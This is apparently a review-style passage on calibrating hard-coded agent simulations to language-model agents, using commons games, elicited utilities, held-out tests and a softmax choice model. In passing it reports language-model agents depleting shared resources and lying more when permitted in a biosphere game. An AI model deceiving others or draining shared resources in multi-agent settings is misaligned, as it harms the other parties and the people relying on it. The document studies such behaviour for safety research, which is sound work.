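# Validating calibrated agent simulations against the held-out behavior of language-model agents

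## Hard-coded agents, language-model agents and held-out tests

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which individual decision-makers, called agents, act in a shared environment and respond to one another. The modeler specifies how each agent behaves, runs the program and observes what the group does. Social scientists began using the method in the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling showed that mild preferences about one's neighbors can produce strongly segregated neighborhoods. AI safety researchers now use it to study how systems built on large language models might fail, especially when several of them interact.

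Some of these safety simulations contain no language model, only hard-coded agents that follow a rule or formula the modeler wrote. For a language-model agent, the program sends a language model a description of the agent's situation, and the model's reply determines what the agent does. We can learn about language models from a simulation of hard-coded agents only if the two kinds of agent behave alike in the respects under study. The straightforward way to check is to run both in the same environment.

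### One lake, two kinds of agent

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a set of simulated commons. The simplest is a fishing lake where five agents share 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, the program carries out all five catches at once, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most twelve months. If the group takes 50 tons from a full lake, the other 50 grow back to 100, so the agents can take at most 10 tons each per month without shrinking the stock.

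To put hard-coded agents in the lake, a modeler needs a utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A simple one for a fisher is

$$U_i = \sum_t \gamma^t x_{i,t}$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the catch of agent $i$ in month $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later ton counts against a ton today.

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) rebuilt the lake with agents that maximize this quantity at $\gamma = 0.9$. The agents chose among eight catch sizes from 0 to 50 tons and learned the value of each size at each stock level over a million steps. Although the values are learned, the agents follow an explicit rule of looking up the stock and taking the catch with the highest value. After training, each agent asked for an average of 48 tons from a full lake. They emptied the lake within the first month,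 and each landed about 20 tons. An agent would have gained nothing by asking for less, because the other four together asked for more fish than the lake held.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also computed the best policy that all five agents could share. Each agent takes 10 tons a month from a full lake, which lasts all twelve months and yields 120 tons per agent. At a discount factor of 0.9, 10 tons a month forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 tons today. The independent maximizers were trying to maximize this discounted value, but they caused the collapse and got only 20 tons each.

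Piatti and colleagues ran the version with language-model agents. The agents read the rules in prose, chose how much to catch, saw what the others had taken and then discussed it. The team also built two more scenarios with the same regrowth rule, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river, and averaged its main results over all three. The table compares two of the models with the hard-coded agents. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means every agent got the same amount.

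| Agents | Months survived | Catch per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, each maximizing its own catch | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Hard-coded, best common policy | 12.0 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 20 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 66 | 0.94 |

Llama-3-8B's agents matched a group of selfish maximizers in months survived and average catch, but they divided the catch far less equally, so the maximizers' rule does not fully explain their behavior. The two set-ups also differed in ways that a proper comparison would remove. GovSim's agents could talk to each other, which cut overuse by 21%, and they could choose any whole number of tons. The language models in the table date from 2024. In a newer run on the same lake, in *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents using that paper's added reasoning procedure each took exactly 10 tons in the first month, without any of them proposing it.

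GovSim is a generative agent-based model, meaning a simulation in which language models choose the agents' actions while it runs. The simulations at issue here use a language model only beforehand, as a source of data. Nobody fitted the maximizers in the table to any language model. Calibration is that missing step: setting a hard-coded agent's parameters from data on a real model. Suppose the modeler adds a weight $a$ on the average catch of the other four agents, $\bar{x}_{-i,t}$:

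$$U_i = \sum_t \gamma^t \left[(1-a)\,x_{i,t} + a\,\bar{x}_{-i,t}\right]$$

Calibrating to GPT-4o then means finding the $a$ and $\gamma$ that bring the simulated fisher's choices closest to GPT-4o's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a weight of this kind in two-player games, one of which involves a shared stock with a collapse threshold, and adds terms for inequality and the environment. The data can be recorded actions or preferences that researchers infer by asking a model to choose between described outcomes. A choice rule then turns the agent's valuation of its options into a probability for each action.

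### Why write the agents by hand

One reason to use hard-coded agents, even when language models can fish in the lake themselves, is that a failure is difficult to explain from observation alone. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that observing a population of language-model agents can establish that a harmful pattern occurs without showing which local conditions suffice to produce it. They want researchers to state a hypothesis about those conditions, implement it, see whether the failure appears, vary the conditions, and compare the result with behavior in deployed systems. Their demonstration used language-model agents on a simulated news feed and varied the visible likes and the order of posts. Hard-coded agents extend this approach by letting researchers change the decision rule as well.

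An experiment with another shared stock gives the clearest illustration. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, modeled four electricity users who also generate power and who draw on a common reserve that regrows, fastest when half full. Each computed agent has the utility

$$u = -\left(f + \tfrac{1}{2}c\right)$$

per round, where $f$ is the energy it must buy from the grid and $c$ the demand it switches off. Nothing in the formula rewards a full reserve for its own sake. The researchers worked out approximately how four self-interested maximizers would behave and then changed the discount factor alone. In the scarcest condition, with $\gamma = 0.95$, the reserve never closed a round below its fastest-regrowing level. With $\gamma = 0.90$ it averaged 58% below. The proposed failure, in which agents drain a supply that they themselves will need,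 thus follows from a small loss of patience with everything else fixed. A researcher can ask a language model to be more patient, but has no way to alter its patience and nothing else.

Language-model agents can also be much slower to run than hard-coded ones. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Agent-Based Urban Mobility Simulations* (2026), one traffic simulation took about 22 seconds with rule-based agents and 79 with help from Google's Gemini. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, ran each of their 96 combinations of settings only once because runs with language-model agents were expensive, which left no way to tell an effect from chance. The longer running time may also bring no change in results. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes a Schelling-type model in which replacing the written rule with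 a language model left the dynamics the same but steeply increased the running time.

Reusing the random seed reproduces a hard-coded run exactly, and anyone can read the rule. Vanhée and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling*, make this the main contrast with language models, whose reasons for a particular choice are hard to trace. Readable rules can still produce surprising results. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewarded each of the five fishers with the group's average catch, the same utility function led the agents to catch 113 tons each under one setting for random exploration during training and 2 tons each under another. But the modeler can find such a cause by changing one setting and rerunning the program.

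The method's weakness is that all this control applies to invented agents. Critics have long complained that agent-based models reflect the modeler's intuitions more than the real world (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*). Calibration only partly answers that complaint.

### What a good fit leaves open

Larooij and Törnberg note that a simulation with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any record. They add that different mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern, so even a match that doesn't come from overfitting shows only that the simulated mechanism could have produced the pattern.

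The energy reserve shows both problems with a single parameter. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also ran the reserve with real language models, four copies of one model at a time. In the scarcest condition, four copies of Grok-4.3 kept the reserve on average 57.6% below the level at which it regrows fastest, almost the same as the 58.2% for the maximizers with $\gamma = 0.90$. The researchers compared Grok's result with those for seven discount factors, which ranged from no depletion to severe depletion, so at least one was likely to be close. They decline to interpret the matching value as Grok's internal discount factor. Limited planning, a partial grasp of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same result.

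A held-out test is stricter because it compares the simulation's predictions with held-out behavior, meaning recorded actions of language-model agents that nobody used to choose or fit the simulation. In the lake example, a modeler might fit $a$ and $\gamma$ to GPT-4o's runs from a full stock, fix those values, and predict what GPT-4o will do from a stock of 60 tons before comparing the prediction with real runs. If the parameters fit only the quirks of the first runs, there would be no reason to expect an accurate prediction.

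The energy study comes close to a held-out test. Under milder scarcity, the maximizers with $\gamma = 0.90$ fall 35.6% short and Grok's agents fall 35.5% short. This match would have been a striking success if the researchers had chosen 0.90 from the harsher condition alone and recorded the 35.6% prediction before looking at Grok's results in the milder one. But they compared both conditions with the benchmark after the runs, so the match is only a promising lead.

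Held-out tests can also separate explanations that fit the same data. An impatient fisher and one who misunderstands regrowth may empty a full lake at the same pace. If both are told how much they can safely take, the second should improve while the first carries on as before. The behavior of a hard-coded agent whose only flaw is impatience (a low $\gamma$) would therefore not change, and adding this information to the language-model agents' prompt would test whether theirs does.

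Bhandary and colleagues encountered this kind of failure. In their game, twenty agents have industry, weapons and a shared biosphere that they all lose if it runs out. The researchers simulated many rule-based populations with randomly drawn preferences. For each experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, they kept the 1% of populations that best matched its resource levels over time and its rate of attacks. The selected populations tracked these aggregates reasonably well, but they did not capture how GPT-5 mini's behavior shifted when the prompt changed, such as when it allowed agents to lie. The response to the prompt was the more informative check, because selecting populations on the aggregates made agreement there close to guaranteed.

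### People as the target, or language models

Much of the writing on simulation and language models concerns a different problem, which is how to simulate people. Larooij and Törnberg review generative agent-based models of human societies and doubt that language models are up to the task. Language models tend to exaggerate stereotypes of social groups, may replay events from their training text, and give outputs that nobody can fully explain, all of which are serious defects in a simulation of people.

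A simulation meant to match language-model agents rather than people has to predict their unrealistic behavior too. If GPT-4o plays a fisherman as a caricature, the caricature is part of the behavior to predict. A GovSim run with GPT-4o agents is a doubtful model of a fishing village but a direct observation of those agents. Papers often propose both uses. Piatti and colleagues, for example, present GovSim both as a test of whether language models cooperate safely and as a possible platform for testing theories of human psychology. Evidence that it serves one purpose is little evidence that it serves the other.

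The second target is hard-coded agents that are supposed to behave like language-model agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a recent example, collected a few dollars' worth of answers from the DeepSeek model, then replaced the members of large language-model societies with surrogates, which are cheap statistical or rule-based stand-ins. It also recorded predictions before the comparison with the language model, and two of them failed.

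Language models have a large practical advantage as a target because a researcher can put them in the same state again and again. Human participants remember earlier play, get bored and expect payment. Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios for each of their games, ran 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once, and started every episode with a fresh context so that nothing carried over. That makes 1,400 episodes for each combination of game, model and assigned persona. The repeats show how much a model's choices vary in the same situation, and the single runs cover more scenarios. The environment is also a program whose rules the researcher knows exactly, such as the rule that the fish double each month. If a simulated lake empties too early, the researcher can rule out a wrong assumption about how fast the fish reproduce.

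A simulation calibrated to language-model agents may not stay accurate, because their behavior can change from one model version to the next. In GovSim, 6.7% of runs with GPT-4 lasted the full twelve months, compared with 40% for GPT-4-turbo and 53.3% for GPT-4o. OpenAI released these three models within about fourteen months, yet parameters fitted to GPT-4 would have been badly wrong for GPT-4o. A setting can matter as much as a version. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, its average shortfall in the scarcest condition dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%, but the same change made no clear difference to GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3.

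The effects of changing a prompt are even harder to predict. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that, contrary to expectation, translating GovSim's prompts into Japanese did not significantly alter the agents' behavior. In the biosphere game, however, explicit permission to lie raised the share of false declarations from 44% to 65%. The actions agents are allowed to take also matter. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), letting agents write their own fishing rules on a version of the GovSim lake raised survival of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage under fatal scarcity. A calibrated parameter therefore describes a particular model version under a particular prompt and reasoning setting, and whether it holds for any other combination has to be tested.

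## Choosing what to calibrate on: stated preferences or recorded actions

To calibrate the simulated fisher, a modeler needs values for $a$, the weight on the other agents' catch, and for the discount factor $\gamma$. The modeler can ask the language model questions, such as whether it would prefer 12 tons for itself and 8 for each of the others, or 10 tons for everyone. Alternatively, the modeler can record the language model's catches as it fishes the lake and find the values of $a$ and $\gamma$ that best reproduce them.

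Stated preferences are easier to collect than recorded actions. Each question takes a single short call, needs no environment, and can cover situations that a run would rarely reach. Recorded actions are closer to what the simulation must predict, but they are harder to interpret. Abels and colleagues point out that a cooperative move may come from concern for the other player, hope of a returned favor, or a wrong idea of what the opponent will do. An agent may also look selfish only because it plans badly. Questions about outcomes avoid these complications because they involve no planning and no opponents, but the answers may be poor predictors of what the model does when it has to act.

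### Turning answers into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. The data for each pair are therefore a proportion, so a model might pick the kayak 15% of the time. Here, "prefers" means only that a model picks one outcome more often than the other.

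The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 for human judgments. It treats the utility of an outcome $o$ as a number that fluctuates from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. The respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability of picking $x$ over $y$ comes to

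$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

If the mean for $x$ is one unit above the mean for $y$ and both standard deviations are 1, the formula gives Φ(0.71), or 76%. If both standard deviations are 0.5, it gives 92%. Fitting searches for the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ values that make the recorded answers most probable.

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes none of these probabilities, so the scale is arbitrary. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes the scale by setting every $\sigma$ to 1 and fitting only the means. Combining utilities from one fit with noise from another, without putting them on the same scale, will produce an agent that is far too erratic or far too consistent.

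### Measuring coherence

A fit of this kind always produces numbers, even from random answers, so Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the answers were coherent enough for a utility function to describe them. They fitted the function on some pairs of outcomes, predicted the favored outcome in other pairs, and counted how often the prediction was right. This held-out accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model. But a simulation also needs the probability of each choice, and held-out accuracy tests only which outcome is favored. A fit that gives the favored outcome a 55% probability scores the same as one that gives it 95%.

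They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. No single ranking can reproduce a cycle. A model that chose at random between the options in each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, whereas the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

The expected-utility test concerns uncertain outcomes, which the researchers call lotteries. An agent has the expected-utility property if its utility for a lottery $L$ equals the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

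$$U(L) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim L}[U(o)]$$

The researchers included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, among the options. They fitted utilities to the lotteries directly and compared these with the probability-weighted averages of their outcomes' utilities. The gap shrank as models grew. It also shrank for events whose probabilities the model had to supply itself, such as a party winning an election when the individual candidates were separate outcomes. This matters for calibration because most hard-coded agents that plan under uncertainty use such averages. If a language model's answers didn't match them, utilities fitted to guaranteed outcomes would give the wrong values for risky ones.

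*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the remaining inconsistencies could be random noise around a single ranking. It derives the maximum intransitivity that any model with independent noise could produce, and reports significantly more in every combination of language model and dataset tested. If a language model switches between several rankings, a simulated agent that draws fresh noise at every move will match its average behavior but not the pattern of its choices.

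A fit can also predict choices well overall but get the fine detail wrong. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses ladders of outcomes that increase in intensity with each step. For GLM-4.5 Base, position on the ladder predicted held-out choices with a score of 79.4%, compared with an expected 66.4% if there were no real relationship. But the model scored only 10.1% on strict monotonicity, which requires every step to be in order. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored higher on both measures, at 96.1% and 80.1%. A fisher deciding between 10 and 11 tons is choosing between neighboring steps, so a fit like the one for GLM-4.5 Base would be of little use there.

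### From utilities to a simulated agent

If the simulated agent chooses among the same outcomes that the questions described, the modeler can use the Thurstonian formula directly as the agent's choice rule. With more than two options, the program draws a utility for each option from its fitted distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. More often, the agent faces outcomes that the questions didn't include, and the modeler needs a formula that covers them.

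Mazeika and colleagues did this for quantities. They fitted utility as a logarithmic function of the amount of each good and then computed exchange rates between goods. GPT-4o's answers, for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same idea would give the weight $a$ in the lake. Suppose the model turns out to be indifferent between one more ton for itself and $k$ more tons for each of the other four agents. In the fisher's utility function the first option adds $1-a$ and the second adds $ak$, so

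$$1-a = ak, \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

An indifference point of three tons gives $a = 0.25$.

To estimate the discount factor, the researchers offered the model a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months, and looked for the sum at which it was indifferent. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The fisher's $\gamma^t$ is exponential, so the modeler would have to change the formula as well as fit it. For example, a hyperbolic agent that values a payment $n$ months away at $1/(1+0.1n)$ of its face value would value a payment one month away at 91% and one a year away at 45%. An exponential agent with the same one-month value would value the payment a year away at only 32%, and would deplete the lake too quickly.

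The noise needs the most care because a language model with no clear preference between two outcomes often picks the same letter even when the outcomes are swapped. GPT-4o leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders, which turns such pairs into 50–50 splits, improved held-out accuracy. But if an environment's prompt always lists the actions in the same order, the real agent might take the first one every time, while a simulated agent with the right utilities would choose at random.

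### Preferred outcomes did not improve the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether rankings built this way predict anything other than further answers. They began by repeating the elicitation with seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. In three of the four domains, the outcomes involved saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different countries, or animals of different species. In the fourth, the outcomes were political policies. Each domain had 136 to 168 outcomes, and Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each of the 28 combinations of language model and domain.

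The 28 fits had a mean accuracy of 0.944 on the 5% of pairs that Zhou and Ackerman had held back, and the worst fit reached 0.889. Saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

The language models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model wrote two texts from prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes. The panel judged 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and domain.

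Texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. If preferred outcomes worked as incentives, these texts should have won clearly more than half the time.

This result could mean that the judges were insensitive to differences or that the models were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt and had the results judged in the same way.

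| Comparison | Win rate of the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect the difference. The harmful outcomes show that the models did not simply ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. After outright refusals were removed, the judges rated the remaining texts worse than those written with no cause given.

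They also checked whether the contrasts in utility were too small. Many were large in everyday terms. In the religion domain, for example, the outcomes at the top of each ranking saved 1,000 people and those at the bottom saved one. A wider gap in fitted utility did not reliably raise the win rate. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either. High-ranked outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt, which the appeal for effort had easily beaten.

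A small incentive effect remains possible, because the panel tied on more than half of the 8,400 pairs and the interval reaches 53.6%. Some prompts told the model to focus solely on its topic, which may have weakened the influence of the promised outcome, although harmful outcomes still had an effect. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models because of the cost. Still, any incentive effect in these seven models must be far smaller than the effect of asking for more effort.

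The important comparison for validation is between the 0.944 and the 51.2%. The held-back pairs used the same outcomes, wording and one-letter answers as the pairs in the fit. High accuracy on them shows that the fit had not merely memorized particular questions. It does not measure how well the utilities predict actions, so a paper that reports "held-out accuracy" for elicited preferences has not tested them on held-out behavior.

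Even the noise in a fit to stated preferences can mislead. Zhou and Ackerman elicited preferences at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and generated the texts at temperature 1. That design is sensible for ranking outcomes, but a modeler who copied the fitted noise into a simulation of agents running at temperature 1 would leave out most of the randomness in their choices.

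### Donations, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a much closer link in one kind of task. They studied five unnamed frontier models and 72 potential donation recipients, all of a single type. To measure preferences, they asked each model which of two recipients had the more positive impact on the world. Each model's answers agreed well with a ranking it produced in one go, with rank correlations of 0.91 or 0.92.

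The researchers then played a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. The correlations between the models' advice and their earlier answers were between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user instead had $100,000 to divide among the entities, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

Refusals also correlated with the models' preferences. The researchers repeated each donation question until the model named one of the two entities, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts for entities they ranked lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Pairs of low-ranked entities produced more refusals than the separate effects of the two entities would suggest.

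Preferences predicted performance less consistently. In this test, the user asked for help with a question from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and promised to donate the prize to a particular entity. Two models answered slightly more accurately when the donation would go to an entity they preferred, one answered slightly less accurately, and two showed no clear relationship. For the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Refusals were also less consistent on these questions, with one model refusing more often for entities it ranked low and another for those it ranked high.

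Slama and colleagues also tried longer tasks, 53 from the GAIA benchmark for general assistants and 16 cybersecurity exercises from Cybench. They found no significant effects, but they compared only each model's five most and five least preferred entities and warn that they could have missed small differences, so these null results are weak evidence. The BoolQ results are stronger because 9,427 questions were enough to detect a difference of even half a percentage point.

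### Why the advice matched and the effort did not

The donation question was very close to the preference question. Both prompts ask for one name from the same pair, and both end with the start of an answer for the model to complete. A model that names one entity as having the more positive impact on the world has little reason to recommend donating to the other. The high correlations are evidence that stated preferences predict donation advice, which users do ask for, but giving that advice is very similar to stating a preference.

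In the writing and reading tasks, the preferred outcome depended on doing something else well. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may push them to do good work whoever benefits, so their preferences have little effect. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations that the models picked up from their training text, without any tendency to pursue what ranks high. Both explanations also fit Zhou and Ackerman's results. In an environment where no user is asking for help, such as a lake with five competing fishers, the preferences could reappear if helpfulness training had suppressed them, but should stay weak if they are only associations.

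The two studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. They used different models and outcomes, and a panel of judges comparing essays probably wouldn't notice an accuracy gain of half a percentage point. In both studies, predictive value dropped sharply when the task changed from naming an outcome to working for it.

### What this means for choices between actions

The simulation has to predict how many tons of fish an agent chooses to take from the lake, not how well the agent fishes. A null result on effort is therefore no direct evidence against using elicited utilities to predict choices, and the donation results are some evidence in favor. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, far more than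 chance would give with many paintings, compared with 36.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

In all these cases, though, the model was choosing between outcomes. A fisher who cares about the others must work out that a smaller catch now leaves more fish to breed, and then catch less. Zhou and Ackerman told the model outright that the sponsor would pay if it wrote the best essay, and its ranking of the outcomes still made no measurable difference. This result should lower confidence in any simulated agent that gives something up now to bring about an outcome its language-model counterpart only says it prefers. Abels and colleagues found more direct evidence in games, where elicited preferences did not consistently predict play.

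A modeler can narrow the gap between stated preferences and recorded actions while still using simple choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers chose between tasks, such as a longer and a shorter version of the same task, and then had to do the one they picked. The Thurstonian formula still applies because the choices are between pairs, but each answer now determines which task the model does next.

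Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared stated and fitted parameters. Four models read medical cases and either diagnosed an illness, ruled it out, or deferred the decision. In a separate prompt, each model gave the probability of illness. The researchers then fitted the relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions, and asked the models to report their own. With GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, the fitted penalties matched 82.2% of decisions and the self-reported ones matched 24.2%. For Llama-4 Scout, the figures were nearly equal, at 61.3% and 60.4%, when the model reported penalties for the specific case. The comparison favors the fitted penalties because they were tested on the same decisions used to fit them. The self-reports are also a cruder kind of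 statement than pairwise choices, since the models had to name the parameters outright.

Recorded actions can reveal little about an agent's preferences when they barely vary. In some settings of the same experiments, the models deferred nearly every case, which leaves little information about how they would weigh a missed illness against a false alarm. Similarly, many combinations of $a$ and $\gamma$ would lead a fisher to take 10 tons in every recorded month. The modeler has to start runs from different stocks, or change what the other agents do, until the fisher's choices vary.

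Fitted costs also changed with the prompt. Yamin and colleagues added the correct probability of illness to the prompt and predicted the benefit by keeping the fitted costs fixed and replacing only the model's belief. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual benefit. Supplying the probability made the models defer less, as if the cost of deferral had risen.

On present evidence, modelers should set the parameters from actions recorded in the environment itself whenever collecting them is practical. This applies whether the model uses a utility function or a plain response curve that gives the frequency of each action in each state. Elicited preferences are still useful for choosing which terms the utility function should contain and for a first guess at their sizes. A modeler who has both kinds of data can also run a second version of the simulation with the elicited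 values and score both versions on the same held-out behavior. Few published studies do this, although the only extra work is eliciting the preferences.

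## Fitting a hard-coded agent to recorded choices

To fit an agent to recorded actions, a modeler needs a log of decisions and a formula that gives the probability of every available action in every state. The modeler then finds the parameter values that make the recorded actions probable. Abels and colleagues call their formula the Preference-Behavior Model (PBM). One set of its parameters describes the agent's preferences, and another describes how the agent turns those preferences into decisions.

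### The log

The language-model agents each played against one scripted partner for one to five rounds. Each round, each player receives 10 tokens, and both choose a whole number from 0 to 10 at the same time. In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, and the two payments normally total more than one token. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their contributions fall short of a threshold. In the resource game, the number is the effort a player puts into harvesting a shared stock.

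Each row of the log pairs a choice with the state in which the agent made it: the rounds left, both players' earnings, the stock if there is one, and the agent's previous choice. The prompt also includes the partner's rule, such as copying the agent's last move, so both the modeler and the language model can predict the partner's response to any action the agent could have taken.

Before fitting, the modeler should check that the recorded actions are real choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their own earlier paper after finding that a limit on response length had left many replies empty. Their program had silently replaced each empty reply with a default move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma the default was defection, and these defaults made up 78% of the rows for the model Kimi K2. In the earlier paper,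 the two had interpreted the defaults as strategically timed defection and fitted a parameter to them. Abels and colleagues instead retried invalid replies up to three times and dropped any that were still invalid.

### From outcomes to action values

The PBM's utility function values the outcome of a whole game:

$$U=\frac{\theta_m M-\theta_{eq}\,G+\theta_{env}E}{10}$$

The money term is $M=(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y$, where $X$ is the agent's total earnings and $Y$ the partner's. The weight $\theta_m$ sets how much money matters, and $\theta_a$ is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings, like $a$ in the lake. $G$ is the size of the gap between $X$ and $Y$, which a positive $\theta_{eq}$ penalizes and a negative one rewards. $E$ is an environmental score that the game reports but never pays out, and $\theta_{env}$ sets how much the environment matters. Dividing by 10 tokens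 puts utility in units of one round's endowment.

The sizes of the three weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ must add up to 1, so only their ratios matter. An agent with $\theta_m = 1/3$ and $\theta_{env} = 2/3$ would give up two tokens for one unit of environmental benefit.

An agent chooses actions rather than outcomes, so the program has to look ahead. It gives action $a$ in state $s$ the value

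$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta U+\delta V(s')\big],\qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $\Delta U$ is the change in utility during this round, $s'$ is the next state, and $V(s')$ is the value of playing as well as possible from there. The value after the last round is zero, so the program starts with the last round and works backward. The discount factor $\delta$ does the same job as $\gamma$ in the lake.

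Suppose a public goods game has two rounds, the partner copies the agent's last move, and each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.9 to the other player. An agent that values only its own money should contribute nothing in the last round, because each token costs it 0.4. In the first round, each token also costs 0.4 but brings in 0.9 a round later, when the partner copies the contribution, so the agent should contribute all 10 tokens if the discount factor $\delta$ is above 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

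### From action values to probabilities

A strict maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest value, predicts poorly even with exactly the right utilities. In the last round of the example, it gives probability 1 to a contribution of zero. If the language model contributes even one token in that round, the whole recorded log has probability 0 under the rule, however well the rule predicts the other decisions. Small errors in the parameters also have large effects. Raising $\delta$ from 0.43 to 0.45 changes the maximizer's first-round contribution from nothing to everything.

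The PBM uses a softmax rule instead, also known as a Boltzmann or logit rule:

$$p(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}$$

The precision $\beta$ controls how closely choices follow the values. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the rule approaches strict maximizing. With $\beta = 20$, the selfish agent in the last round contributes nothing 55% of the time, one token 25% of the time and two tokens 11% of the time. It has the same utilities as the maximizer, but it sometimes chooses actions slightly worse than the best one. Abels and colleagues also ran an almost strict maximizer, with $\beta = 10{,}000$. At that precision, an action worth one token less to a selfish agent than its best action is about $10^{434}$ times less likely.

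The rule describes choices that tend toward the better actions, whatever process produced them. It doesn't assume that the language model computes these values and then randomizes its choice. Part of the randomness comes from the sampling temperature, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out that fitting precision to choices cannot separate this part from the model's own inconsistency. The PBM's fitted precision therefore applies to agents running at temperature 0.6, the setting used in the experiments.

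Three further parameters cover other departures from maximizing:

- **Repetition bias, $b$.** The program adds $b$ to $\beta Q$ for the action the agent took last time. With $b = 1$, the odds of repeating that action rise by a factor of about 2.7. A negative $b$ favors switching.
- **Planning weight, $\omega$.** This is the probability that the agent looks only at the current round when it decides. Discounting shrinks the future by the same factor in every decision, whereas $\omega$ mixes decisions made with full foresight and decisions made with none.
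- **Lapse rate, $\epsilon$.** This is the probability that the agent picks an action completely at random. Softmax errors are mostly near misses, but a lapse is as likely to hit a terrible action as a good one.

The complete choice rule is

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\epsilon}{n}+(1-\epsilon)\big[\omega\,p_1(a)+(1-\omega)\,p_H(a)\big]$$

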